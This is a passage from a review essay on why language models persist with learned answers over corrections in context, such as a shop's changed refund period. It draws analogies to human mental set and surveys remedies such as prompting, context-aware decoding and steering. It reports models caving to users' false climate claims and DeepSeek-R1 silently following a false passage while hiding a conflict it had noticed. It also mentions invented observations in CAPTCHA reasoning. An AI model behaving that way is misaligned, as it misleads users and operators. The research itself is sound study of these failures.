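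The prompt's wording had some of the largest effects. In Qwen3-14B, beginning the final line with "Of course, the capital of…" instead of asking a plain question changed the share of learned answers by 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-line statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made all 31 models more likely to give the new answer, typically by about 19 points. Adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of new answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in some other models by nearly 40 points. An operator who tests a correction with only one phrasing of the customer's question therefore learns very little about how reliably the model will use the correction when the wording changes.

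The plausibility of the new answer also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model had learned that a boulder made them, a passage could give a plausible alternative, such as the gravity of Mars, or an implausible one, such as a dance party. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned.

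The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible. So a plausible passage strongly influenced the answers even when the model was told to ignore it. A change from 30 days to 14 is plausible, so models would probably reject it less often than they reject the claim that London is the capital of Poland.

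The correction in the refund example, "changed from 30 days to 14", may be less effective because it repeats the old number. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Kortukov and colleagues (2024) in which models were more likely to keep a learned answer if it appeared anywhere in the context, even as a distraction.

The source of a statement could also make a difference. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates this effect by attributing equally plausible facts to different sources, such as a newspaper, a government or someone on social media. An operator doesn't fit neatly among these sources because it is reporting its own policy, so it can hardly be wrong about the refund period in the way a newspaper can.

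### How recall and copying compete

Researchers can see part of the mechanism inside open models. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing the next one. In the Poland prompt, a head that carries "London" forward makes London a more likely answer, while other components retrieve what the model stored in training and make Warsaw more likely.

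Yu and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Fouilhé and colleagues repeated, identified attention heads that promote the answer in the context and others that promote the memorized answer. If switching off a head makes the model give the context's answer, London, more often, that head was helping to produce the memorized answer, Warsaw. Jin and colleagues (2024) built on this with a method that disables or overwrites the heads responsible for a conflict.

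Li and colleagues (2025) found that an attention head can switch between favoring the learned fact and favoring the one in the prompt when the conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head therefore doesn't reliably push a model toward either answer, and the effects of adjusting several don't simply add up. A method tuned on capital cities might have no effect on errors about refund periods, or might make them worse.

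Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at when the competition ends. They calculated which answer each layer would favor if the model stopped there, using the gap

gap = log P(new answer) − log P(learned answer)

If a layer gives London a probability of 60% and Warsaw 20%, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1, and swapping the probabilities makes it −1.1. In every model family, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the layers. This suggests that the models settle on an answer late, although earlier layers might already hold a preference in a form that the method can't detect.

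Whether a model recalls a learned fact or copies the one it is given also depends on its later training, not only on how firmly the fact is stored. Two versions of Ministral 3 start from the same base models but differ in their later training. Compared with the base models, the version trained to follow instructions kept the learned capital 41 points more often, and the version trained to reason kept it 14 points less often. Mental sets in people appear to grow with practice, but Luchins's experiments had no equivalent of a late stage of training that changes how much a person trusts what they read.

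This evidence only partly supports the comparison with people. In chess, a player's first idea seems to direct their gaze away from the squares that would suggest a better one. A model might keep an old fact without any similar effect, because the new fact could reach the final layers at full strength and still be outweighed by a stronger memory. The comparison would be closer if researchers found that a familiar fact weakens the attention heads that pick up the correction.

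Interventions inside the model are of little use to an operator who rents it through a commercial service. The operator can instead run a program that checks the output and, for example, replaces any outdated functions in the code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* points out that this leaves the outdated knowledge in the model.

### Failures that have other causes

A chatbot that answers "30 days" despite the correction may have relied on a strongly learned fact, but it may also have treated the correction as unreliable, relied on someone else's statement or failed to take the system prompt into account.

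Distrust is the easiest of these to recognize if the operator can read the model's reasoning, as with Gemini and the date. Better evidence should also reduce it. Karpathy's session ended when the model could look up the date itself. A person with a mental set may not need any evidence if something prompts them to look again.

Conflicting instructions can also cause errors, even when the model learned nothing about the shop in training. A customer may write that the shop's website still promises 30 days, or a search tool may return last year's policy, so the model has to decide which statement to follow. Developers generally train models to put the operator's instructions above the customer's, but a retrieved web page has no obvious rank. A conflict may also explain the error in the transcript case, where the operator's request to fix errors competed with its request to leave version numbers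 alone. An operator could test for this by removing the competing statement and seeing whether the error disappears.

Models also follow a user's requirements less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested this over 50 turns and found a decline even when there was only one requirement, stated at the start. When requirements were added or replaced at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. The best model declined by up to 12% in three of the test's settings. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, which is a concern for operators because a correction is a kind of replacement.

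*DIAL* (2026) attributes this drift to attention, which gives an early instruction less weight as the conversation grows. If so, the chatbot should give the right refund period at first and the wrong one later, whereas a learned fact should cause errors from the first reply. An operator could also add a correction about an invented product, for which the model has no old answer. Declining attention would affect both corrections about equally, so extra errors on the real product would suggest that the learned fact caused them.

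In *Experience Rot*, the documentation worked far better in the task message than in the system prompt. This may have been because the task message was more recent or because the agents treated it as more relevant to the job, and these causes are hard to separate in practice. A stronger memory of the old usage can't explain the difference, since the agents had the same experience in both conditions.

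### Accepting false context

A model that follows whatever is in its context would score perfectly on most knowledge-conflict tests, but it would work very badly as a shop's customer service chatbot. If a customer typed that the refund period is now 60 days, the chatbot would accept it.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, tended to follow the text it was given over the facts it had learned. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a case in which the model was asked where the Arctic Circle crosses Norway and given a passage that wrongly gave the answer as Oslo. In its working, the model wrote that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north and the Arctic Circle at about 66.5, and it named a mountain range near the true crossing. It then followed the passage and answered Oslo.

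This is nearly the reverse of the infertile rabbits example, where the model replaced an odd condition with the familiar one. It isn't clearly a mistake, because someone who supplies a passage with a question may want an answer based on the passage. The fault is that the model answered only "Oslo", so the user never learned of the conflict the model had found.

The researchers also gave DeepSeek-R1 32 short film reviews labeled positive or negative, with some of the labels reversed, and then a new review to label. They counted how often the model still gave the new review its true label.

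| Share of labels reversed | True label given | Average length of working, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

The model had surely learned what a positive review looks like, but a few dozen contrary examples overturned this almost completely. Habits from training can therefore be quite easy to override when the context consistently points the other way. When three quarters of the labels were reversed, the model sometimes searched for elaborate rules in its working, such as whether the letter "e" appears an even number of times.

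Newer models also give in to users who are wrong. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. This weakness differs from trusting a passage, because the user offers pressure rather than a document. But the same chatbot might ignore its operator's correction and then accept a customer's false claim.

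Operators therefore need to measure both how often a model rejects genuine corrections and how often it accepts false claims. Suppose a model accepts 95 of 100 genuine corrections from its operator and 90 of 100 false claims from customers. It rarely persists with an old answer, but it hardly distinguishes the shop's policy from a customer's invention. A second model that accepts 85 of the corrections and 5 of the false claims would persist more often but be much safer for the shop. Methods for getting models to follow corrections need to be tested for both errors too, since anything that makes a model rely more on its context may also make it more likely to accept false claims.

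## What weakens the habit in people, and whether it works on models

Writing "Don't be blind" on a sheet of paper led more than half of Luchins's schoolchildren to use the short method. An operator whose chatbot keeps giving an old refund period would like an equally simple fix. Researchers have tried rough equivalents of most of the human remedies on language models, along with a few that can't be tried on people. They have mostly tested them on puzzles and passages, and rarely on operators' corrections.

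### Telling the model to read carefully

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried a warning on 23 models from early 2025, telling them that the problems contained no errors and that they should stick to the literal wording. The test used 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, each with an original and an altered version. In one original problem, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive toward each other, and the solver has to work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

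On average, the warning raised scores on the altered problems from about 21% to 26% and lowered scores on the originals from about 73% to 70%. The effect varied a lot between models. o1 rose from 30% to 41% on the altered problems with no drop on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro rose from 21% to 32%, but its score on the originals fell from 82% to 44%. Models often became too strict. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, for example, a model might question the definition of fairness and refuse to give a definite answer.

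The small gain adds to Jang and colleagues' evidence that mistaking the altered detail for a typo isn't the only reason models make these errors. But neither group's message is much like Luchins's warning, which hinted that there was something to find. Telling a model that a problem contains no errors may even suggest that the problem is an ordinary one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to use outside knowledge and not to make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on their altered puzzles rose by between 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). These instructions don't mention that a puzzle may have changed. The prompt also required a fixed reply format, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to mark. The scores cover only altered puzzles, and the same instructions could easily lower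 accuracy on the originals, because a solver who can't use outside knowledge can't know that lions unfed for three years are dead.

Instructions also have a limited effect when a passage contradicts a learned fact. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, told six open models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. Scores rose by 3.4 points on one set of questions, to 60.3, and by 1.2 points on another, to 64.8.

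Their measurements may explain why the gains were so small. They changed the prompt and measured how much less likely the models' original answers became. Replacing the instruction with its opposite, which told the model to ignore the passage, made little difference. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one lowered the logarithm of the answers' probability about 22 times as much. An operator may therefore gain more from stating the new policy more fully than from telling the model more sternly to follow it.

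### Removing the familiar wording

In chess, the most reliable remedy was to make the familiar mate impossible. An altered puzzle no longer has its old solution, but its wording still brings that solution to mind. Malek and colleagues removed the wording too. They rewrote their chameleon puzzle to be about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can still meet in pairs until everyone supports Chelsea.

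The table gives the percentage of 64 puzzles that six of the nine models solved in each version.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version, familiar wording | Trivial version, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models improved with the new wording, by about 11 points on average, though the way the researchers selected the rewrites probably inflated the gain. For GPT-4o, the new wording closed most of the gap between its scores on the trivial and original puzzles. For o1, it closed only a third of the gap, so familiar wording can't be the whole problem.

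This remedy is hard to use in practice. A customer's question about refunds has no famous wording to remove. An operator could have the model restate each question in neutral terms before answering, but o1 went wrong on the Linda problem when restating it.

### Starting again with a clean context

A break helped Smith and Blankenship's volunteers after they had seen misleading words, but it didn't reliably help Wiley's baseball fans, whose knowledge came back as soon as they saw the puzzle again. A new session removes everything that happened in a model's old one, so it would avoid the whole drop in Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score that Wang and colleagues' long dialogues caused. But it wouldn't remove an old refund period stored in the weights, which comes back when someone asks the question, as the fans' knowledge did when they saw the puzzle.

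Clearing the context can also make things worse, as it did when Gumaan deleted an agent's failed attempts from its record. Short descriptions of the failures worked better, so an operator who resets a long session should probably carry over a short note of what has changed.

Extra material in the context also makes models reason at less length about the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested whether a prompt asking for maximum effort would offset this. The prompt lengthened the models' reasoning by 10% to 15% both with and without the extra material, so the extra material still shortened it by the same proportion. Shorter reasoning isn't the same as persisting with an old answer, but the result suggests that an operator can't make up for a cluttered context by asking the model to try harder.

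### More reasoning

Time pressure made Luchins's pupils more rigid, but unlimited time didn't help the chess players who had already thought of smothered mate. The evidence on models is also mixed. When Yan and colleagues turned on reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the altered problems fell from 26.8% to 25.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 21.4% to 23.8%, but differences that small could be chance. On the original problems, the models improved by 3 and 8 points, so the extra reasoning mainly helped where the familiar method was right.

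In Malek and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons at length, scored 17 points lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on the trivial puzzles and 22 points lower on the reworded ones, so the familiar wording was not the only cause. In Jang and colleagues' puzzles, reasoning mode lowered the scores of three of the four models in which it could be switched on and off.

Reasoning worked much better in a test of logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) asked models whether short arguments were valid. One argument was that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. When it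 wrote out its reasoning, it correctly judged 93% of the valid arguments with false conclusions, and its accuracy on those with true conclusions barely fell.

These arguments have no well-known solution for a model to drift toward as it reasons, and a model that writes out the premises can check them against a simple rule. Strong reasoning models got good results in the mARC-QA follow-up, which fits this explanation fairly well.

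Reasoning can also replace one kind of error with another. *IndustryCode* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning cut Doubao 1.6's rate of reasoning failures on industrial coding tasks from 11.8% to 0.8%. But the rate of "context confusion", failing to adhere to the material in the prompt, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%, and misinterpretations of the problem doubled to 30.4%. The errors that increased would matter more to an operator who needs a model to follow a correction.

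Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash did far better on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions with high reasoning effort than with minimal, so reasoning may now help more than it did. An operator can check this quickly by asking a model the same questions about a corrected fact at both settings.

### Writing down the facts first

If a chess player's first idea directs their attention, it might help to record everything on the board before having any ideas. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) examined about 192,000 samples of reasoning from 18 models, along with recordings of people thinking aloud. The models most often began constructing a solution before they had set out the problem. When people or models reasoned successfully, they first identified the relevant features and constraints.

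The researchers then gave models instructions that followed the order of successful solutions. These instructions raised the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, by 9.7 points, but lowered the accuracy of weaker models. The problems weren't altered versions of familiar ones, so the result shows only that strong models can benefit from being told to set out the problem first.

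Chen and colleagues tried something similar on altered medical cases. They built an agent from Qwen3-32B that works in four steps:

1. It lists its first guesses and, separately, writes a neutral summary that marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches the medical literature for evidence that would distinguish the possible diagnoses.
3. It works out what each diagnosis would lead a doctor to expect, and counts missing findings against it.
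4. It weighs its first guesses, the evidence and similar cases it has solved before, and chooses a diagnosis.

The solved cases came from a practice stage in which GPT-5 flagged the agent's errors and gave it up to three rounds of correction. The table shows results with and without the solved cases. For each version, the last three columns break down the pairs whose original case it got right.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Originals correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Gave a third diagnosis |
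|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| With structured reasoning | 55% | 38% | 36% | 26% |
| With structured reasoning and solved cases | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

The persistence rate fell by about ten points, from 43.46% to 33.75%, but the share of correct switches rose by only about five. The rest of the drop came from switches to a third diagnosis, which was also wrong. Adding the solved cases lowered the persistence rate further but did not increase the share of correct switches. The solved cases helped mainly on the original cases.

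The before-and-after comparison also covers different sets of pairs. The full agent got many more originals right, so its persistence rate includes pairs that were left out of Qwen3-32B's rate because the model alone got the original wrong. The agent also looks things up and has practised on cases from the same collection, so it is unclear how much of the change came from writing down the findings.

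Working with a partner can also bring neglected facts into view, and it may have helped Wiley and Jolly's baseball fans. Copies of one model are probably poor partners, because they will often have the same first idea. In the MDAgent set-up, discussion between copies of Qwen3-32B lowered the persistence rate only slightly and made the original diagnoses worse, although the copies switched correctly about as often as Chen and colleagues' elaborate agent. Giving the copies different information, or using different models, would better imitate a human partner.

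### Varied practice

Students in DeCaro's study used a shortcut more often if they had started with problems that allowed it. A single extinction problem, which the practiced method can't solve, also seems to have made many of the students in Crooks and McNeil's study more flexible on later problems.

In the nearest test on models, Yan and colleagues showed nine models one or five altered problems with their solutions, then gave them a different altered problem to solve. One example raised scores by about 4 points on average, and five raised them by about 10. Showing the original version of the test problem with its solution raised scores by 5 points, and by nearly 13 when combined with the warning to read literally, although it might have seemed likely to strengthen the habit. Having both versions in the prompt may help a model detect what has changed.

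Examples were particularly useful for problems altered so that they had no solution. Without help, all nine models answered fewer than 15% of these correctly, because they usually made up a solution. The warning added about 11 points, one example of an unsolvable problem added about 14, and both together added 27. GPT-4.5 went from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3% to 11%. These scores cover only altered problems, so they don't show whether the examples also made models reject solvable problems.

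Examples in a prompt affect a model only while they are in its context, so a lasting change would require training. Later training can have a large effect, as it did on how often the two versions of Ministral 3 kept a learned capital city. For logic problems, Bertolazzi and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models on arguments containing made-up words, so that the models couldn't rely on whether a conclusion sounded true.

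Training on altered riddles might teach a model something too narrow. After thousands of them, it might learn that riddles usually have a changed word and start getting the unaltered ones wrong. It might also learn nothing that helps it apply a changed refund policy. A fair test would train a model on altered riddles, then test it on new altered riddles, unaltered riddles, altered medical cases and corrected facts. If it improved only on the new altered riddles, that would show it had learned about riddles. Improvement on the medical cases and corrected facts, with no loss on the unaltered riddles, would suggest that it had become more flexible.

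### Context-aware decoding

Some remedies have no human counterpart because they use a language model's internal numbers. For example, a computer can run the model on a problem once with a given fact and once without it, then in effect subtract one attempt from the other.

*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced a method called context-aware decoding. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the context and once with only the question. The method then gives each word y a new score:

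score(y) ∝ p(y | context, question)^(1+a) / p(y | question)^a

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. At a = 0, the model chooses words as usual. Larger values favor words that the context made more likely and penalize those the model would have chosen without it.

Suppose the context contains the shop's new refund period, and the model has only two possible answers. The table uses invented probabilities and a = 1.

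| Answer | Probability with the correction | Probability without it | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20 | 89% |
| 30 days | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38 | 11% |

Ordinarily the model would favor 30 days. But the correction made 14 days eight times as likely, and the method gives extra weight to answers that the correction made more likely. With these numbers, even a strength of 0.2 would make 14 days the more likely answer.

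Lee and colleagues tested the method on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On passages that contradicted a learned fact, it raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1. On ordinary passages, where the familiar answer was correct, the score fell from 74.7 to 72.6. Doubling the method's strength increased that loss to 7.7 points.

One error shows where the loss comes from. When asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, with a passage that lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", Llama 3.1 8B normally answers Rashida Jones. With context-aware decoding, it answered Zooey Rice. The model was already likely to give the actor's name without the passage, so the passage did little to raise that name's probability. Context-aware decoding therefore favored other words from the passage that the model would have been unlikely to produce without it.

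Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by making two comparisons, which can have different strengths. One replaces the passage with an unrelated passage, and the other replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The combined method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it took about three times as long to generate an answer. A version of the method also helped with instructions that conflict with memory. When a prompt asked for a well-known quotation with a different last word, comparing it with a prompt that differed only in the requested word raised accuracy from 66% to 72%.

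A more serious weakness is that context-aware decoding can't distinguish a correction from a false claim. If a customer wrongly says that the refund period is 60 days and the probabilities are the same as in the table, the false answer also gets 89%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They asked each model three versions of a question to check that it knew the answer, then gave it a false passage. Exact-match scores were below 6 out of 100. An adaptive method raised them to between 16 and 33 without lowering scores on true passages.

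The adaptive method checks whether the model gives its top word a higher probability with the context or without it. If the probability is higher with the context, the method amplifies the context's influence. Otherwise, it blends the model's probabilities with and without the context.

This rule would fail in the refund example. The model gives its top answer, 30 days, a probability of 0.95 without the correction and 0.60 with it, so blending the two would leave 30 days with at least 0.60. The method would discount a genuine correction because the model had learned the old fact well. A model's certainty is weak evidence of whether the shop or the customer is right. The operator knows which text it wrote, so amplifying only that text would make more sense.

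### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Researchers average the activations for each of two kinds of prompt, subtract the second average from the first, and add the difference to the activations while the model answers. This pushes the model toward processing its current prompt as it would the first kind.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used steering to make models judge an argument by its logic and not by whether its conclusion was true. They subtracted the average for prompts about truth from the average for prompts about validity, and added one and a half times the difference at a single layer. To measure the bias, they used the gap

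content effect = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) + (A₃ − A₄)]

where the four values are the model's accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions (A₁), valid arguments with false conclusions (A₂), invalid arguments with false conclusions (A₃) and invalid arguments with true conclusions (A₄). Zero means that the truth of the conclusion has no overall effect on the model's judgment.

Steering lowered Qwen2.5-32B's gap from 0.348 to 0.072, but its overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that the model lost roughly 13 points on the easy arguments, where logic and belief agree, and gained roughly 14 on the hard ones. Having the model write out its working produced a gap almost as small, 0.096, without that loss.

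The results for Qwen3-14B look better. The gap fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and accuracy was 96.7%. But the paper reports the same 96.7% for that model with written-out working and no steering, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer with the best combination of accuracy and low bias, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

An operator would want to steer the model from answering from memory toward answering from the context. But there is evidence that a single attention head can favor either source, depending on the details of the conflict, so the same steering adjustment may not work for every correction. An operator that rents a model and receives only text can't steer it. It can't use context-aware decoding either, because that requires the probabilities of all the possible next words.

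### Costs on ordinary questions

Most of a shop's customers don't ask about the one policy that has changed, so a remedy that runs on every question must do very little harm when the familiar answer is correct. The table shows each remedy's effect, in percentage points, when the familiar answer is wrong and when it is correct, where researchers measured both or their figures allow an estimate. The tests differ too much to rank the remedies by size of gain.

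| Remedy | Familiar answer or belief is wrong | Familiar answer or belief is right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to read literally (Yan and colleagues) | +5 | −3 |
| Reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Yan and colleagues) | −2 | +3 |
| Reasoning mode, Gemini 2.0 Flash (Yan and colleagues) | +2 | +8 |
| Context-aware decoding (Lee and colleagues) | +8 | −2 |
| Decoding with two comparisons (Lee and colleagues) | +7 | +1 |
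| Written-out working on logic, Qwen2.5-32B (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | about +26 | about 0 |
| Steering on logic, Qwen2.5-32B (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | about +14 | about −13 |

If a remedy raises accuracy by g points on questions about corrected facts and lowers it by c points on all others, it reduces total errors only when corrected facts make up more than c / (g + c) of the questions. That threshold is 2.1 / (7.8 + 2.1), or about 21%, for context-aware decoding and about 40% for the warning to read literally. Few shops get anywhere near that many questions about a changed policy. A wrong refund promise may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, which lowers the threshold, but it would usually be better to apply the remedy only to questions about the corrected fact.

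### Wording an operator's correction

An operator that can change only the text in the context can still choose where to put the correction and how to phrase it. The best-supported choice is to repeat the correction near the customer's question. Moving information out of the system prompt and closer to the request helped most of the models in *ViAdminShift* and the agents in *Experience Rot*. Both tests involved outdated information, though neither used a shop's policy.

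A program can add the correction to each relevant message automatically, which makes those messages a few words longer. But official corrections then appear in the same place as the customer's own claims, so a customer could type something that looks like a notice from the shop. The operator would also need to check how often the model acts on a forged one.

It is less clear whether a correction should name the old value. Kortukov and colleagues found that mentioning the old answer makes models more likely to keep it, which is a reason to write "the refund period is 14 days" and leave out the 30. But if an old help page in the context still gives the 30-day figure, saying that it no longer applies could help the model choose between the two figures. Their experiments used contradictory passages, so an operator should try both versions.

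The operator could also have the model quote the correction before it answers. The new figure would then appear immediately before the model has to choose, and the operator could see whether the model had found the right policy. The evidence for this is indirect and partly discouraging. GPT-5's errors on the altered medical cases suggest that a model can repeat a fact and still not use it. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that imposing an order of work may help a strong model and hurt a weak one. Customers would also get a longer reply to every question, unless the operator's software removed the quotation first.

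## How far the cases share a cause

If errors on altered puzzles and errors about a refund policy have different causes, a remedy that helps with the first may not help with the second. The table compares the cases on four points that bear on the cause.

| Case | Source of the habit | Does the old answer still work? | Did the solver register the change? | Who announced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
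| Water jars | Minutes of practice | On critical problems only | On the extinction problem, where the formula gives the wrong amount | Nobody |
| Chess | Years of play | Usually, but a better move exists | Nothing had changed in the critical problem | Nobody |
| Altered riddles and puzzles | Training | Rarely | Usually unclear | Nobody |
| Medical cases | Training | Possible in some, impossible in others | Often, in GPT-5's written reasoning | Nobody |
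| Long dialogues with one method | The context | Usually | Nothing marked a change | Nobody |
| Stated conditions | Training | No | Often, sometimes as a suspected typo | The user |
| Operators' corrections | Training | No | Varies from case to case | The operator |

An operator's correction has little in common with the jar and chess problems. Nobody told the people solving those problems that anything had changed, and the familiar method usually still worked, whereas an operator states the new fact outright and the old answer is wrong. The closest human cases are Wiley's accountants and bridge players, because they knew about the new rule.

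Models can also adjust only partly to a change. The nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested used a trick in 82.7% of their replies to the original riddles and 49.7% of their replies to the altered ones. If they had responded only to the riddle form, the two figures would have been about the same.

### A familiar pattern that directs later work

Kim et al. and Chen et al. explain the medical errors much as psychologists explain the chess results. Familiar features of a problem activate a habitual strategy, which interferes with a better one. In the case of the man without a brain, the blood thinners suggest a brain bleed, and the model has to override that suggestion.

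Kim and colleagues also suspect that many of the errors come from the lack of a world model, an internal representation of causes that could rule out impossible events. This is a different explanation from mental set, because a model that can't rule out a bleed in a missing brain might make the same mistake even if the case didn't mention blood thinners.

Mental set best explains errors on critical problems. Bilalić and colleagues' chess players saw the board as it was, and those who missed the three-move mate could find it once the familiar mate was no longer possible. They hadn't overlooked a changed word or corrected a misprint, so explanations that depend on either can't account for their error.

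*TuringSpace* (2026) gives newer evidence that a model's first idea can direct its later reasoning. It tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. Each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that they could no longer solve the puzzle. In one attempt, a model worked out where a falling block would land but submitted the cell it had chosen first because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

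When the models reasoned for longer, they tended to defend the wrong belief. Invented observations appeared in 58% of cases in the quarter with each model's shortest reasoning and 85% in the quarter with its longest. This is only a correlation, since a hard puzzle could cause both longer reasoning and inventions, and longer reasoning has more room for an invention. The wrong belief also came from a misread screen rather than an old answer, so the study supports the claim that an early idea shapes what follows, but not that the idea comes from familiarity.

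The water jar test for models would check whether a model told to use the fewest pours misses a short method after several examples of the long formula but finds it without them. Only this explanation predicts that difference, because the problem contains no changed detail to overlook or correct, and the training text is the same in both conditions.

### Text that was common in training

McCoy and colleagues expect language models to do better when the task, the correct answer or the question is common in internet text, because the models learn by predicting such text. They expect this even on tasks with exact rules, where how common something is shouldn't matter. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

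| Task | What was common or rare | Accuracy when common | Accuracy when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Writing in a simple cipher | The text to encode | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the task was to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

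This account can explain why models persist with an old answer, because that answer is probably by far the most common text after a famous question. But it also covers errors that have nothing to do with an old answer. For example, GPT-4 decoded a message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct text was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4's version is fluent, but nobody had ever given it as the answer to a similar question.

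The explanations based on frequency and on mental set can both be true. Kim and colleagues cite the work on frequency to explain why models would be prone to a set. In their view, training makes some answers much more likely than others, and familiar wording then triggers those answers.

Reasoning weakens the effect of frequency but doesn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. The model decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable wording and 47% of those with the least probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The difference came back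 on a harder task, sorting words that all began with "i", which o1-preview did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A model may favor probable words whenever it generates text, and when it compares several lines of reasoning, it may select the one whose answer seems most plausible. The second would fit the case of the infertile rabbits, where the model's reasoning included the right reading and then dropped it.

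Frequency alone doesn't explain all the results. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studied words such as "may", which can express permission but more often expresses possibility. Models preferred the more frequent meaning only when the surrounding text didn't settle which one was right. The text of an altered riddle usually does settle the answer, yet most models still often ignored that text. A whole riddle may influence models more strongly than a single word does, but anyone who explains the results by frequency would have to show that. The two versions of Ministral 3 showed that later training matters too.

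Researchers can test frequency separately by using questions that have no famous version. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count letters, and it answered 30 both when there were 30 and when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. A row of 29 letters doesn't activate a practised method, look like a misprint or nearly match a remembered fact, so only frequency predicts this error. Current models would need a harder version, because a test they always pass can't show a difference.

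### Assuming that the writer made a slip

A person who reads "the mother gave the candle the daughter" will probably assume that the writer left out "to". This is a sensible way to read, and a model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle might be doing the same thing. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the rule for such cases:

P(meaning | text) ∝ P(text | meaning) × P(meaning)

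A reader should weigh how likely each meaning was before seeing the text and how likely a writer who meant it was to write this exact text.

Suppose 99 people want to ask the famous riddle for every one who wants to ask the altered version. Someone who wants the altered version will almost always type it correctly. Someone who wants the famous one will type the altered text only by mistake, with probability s. Given the altered text, the odds that the writer meant the famous riddle are then 99 × s to 1, so the famous riddle is the more likely meaning only if s is more than 1 in 99.

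| Chance that a slip produces this exact text | Chance that the writer meant the famous riddle |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

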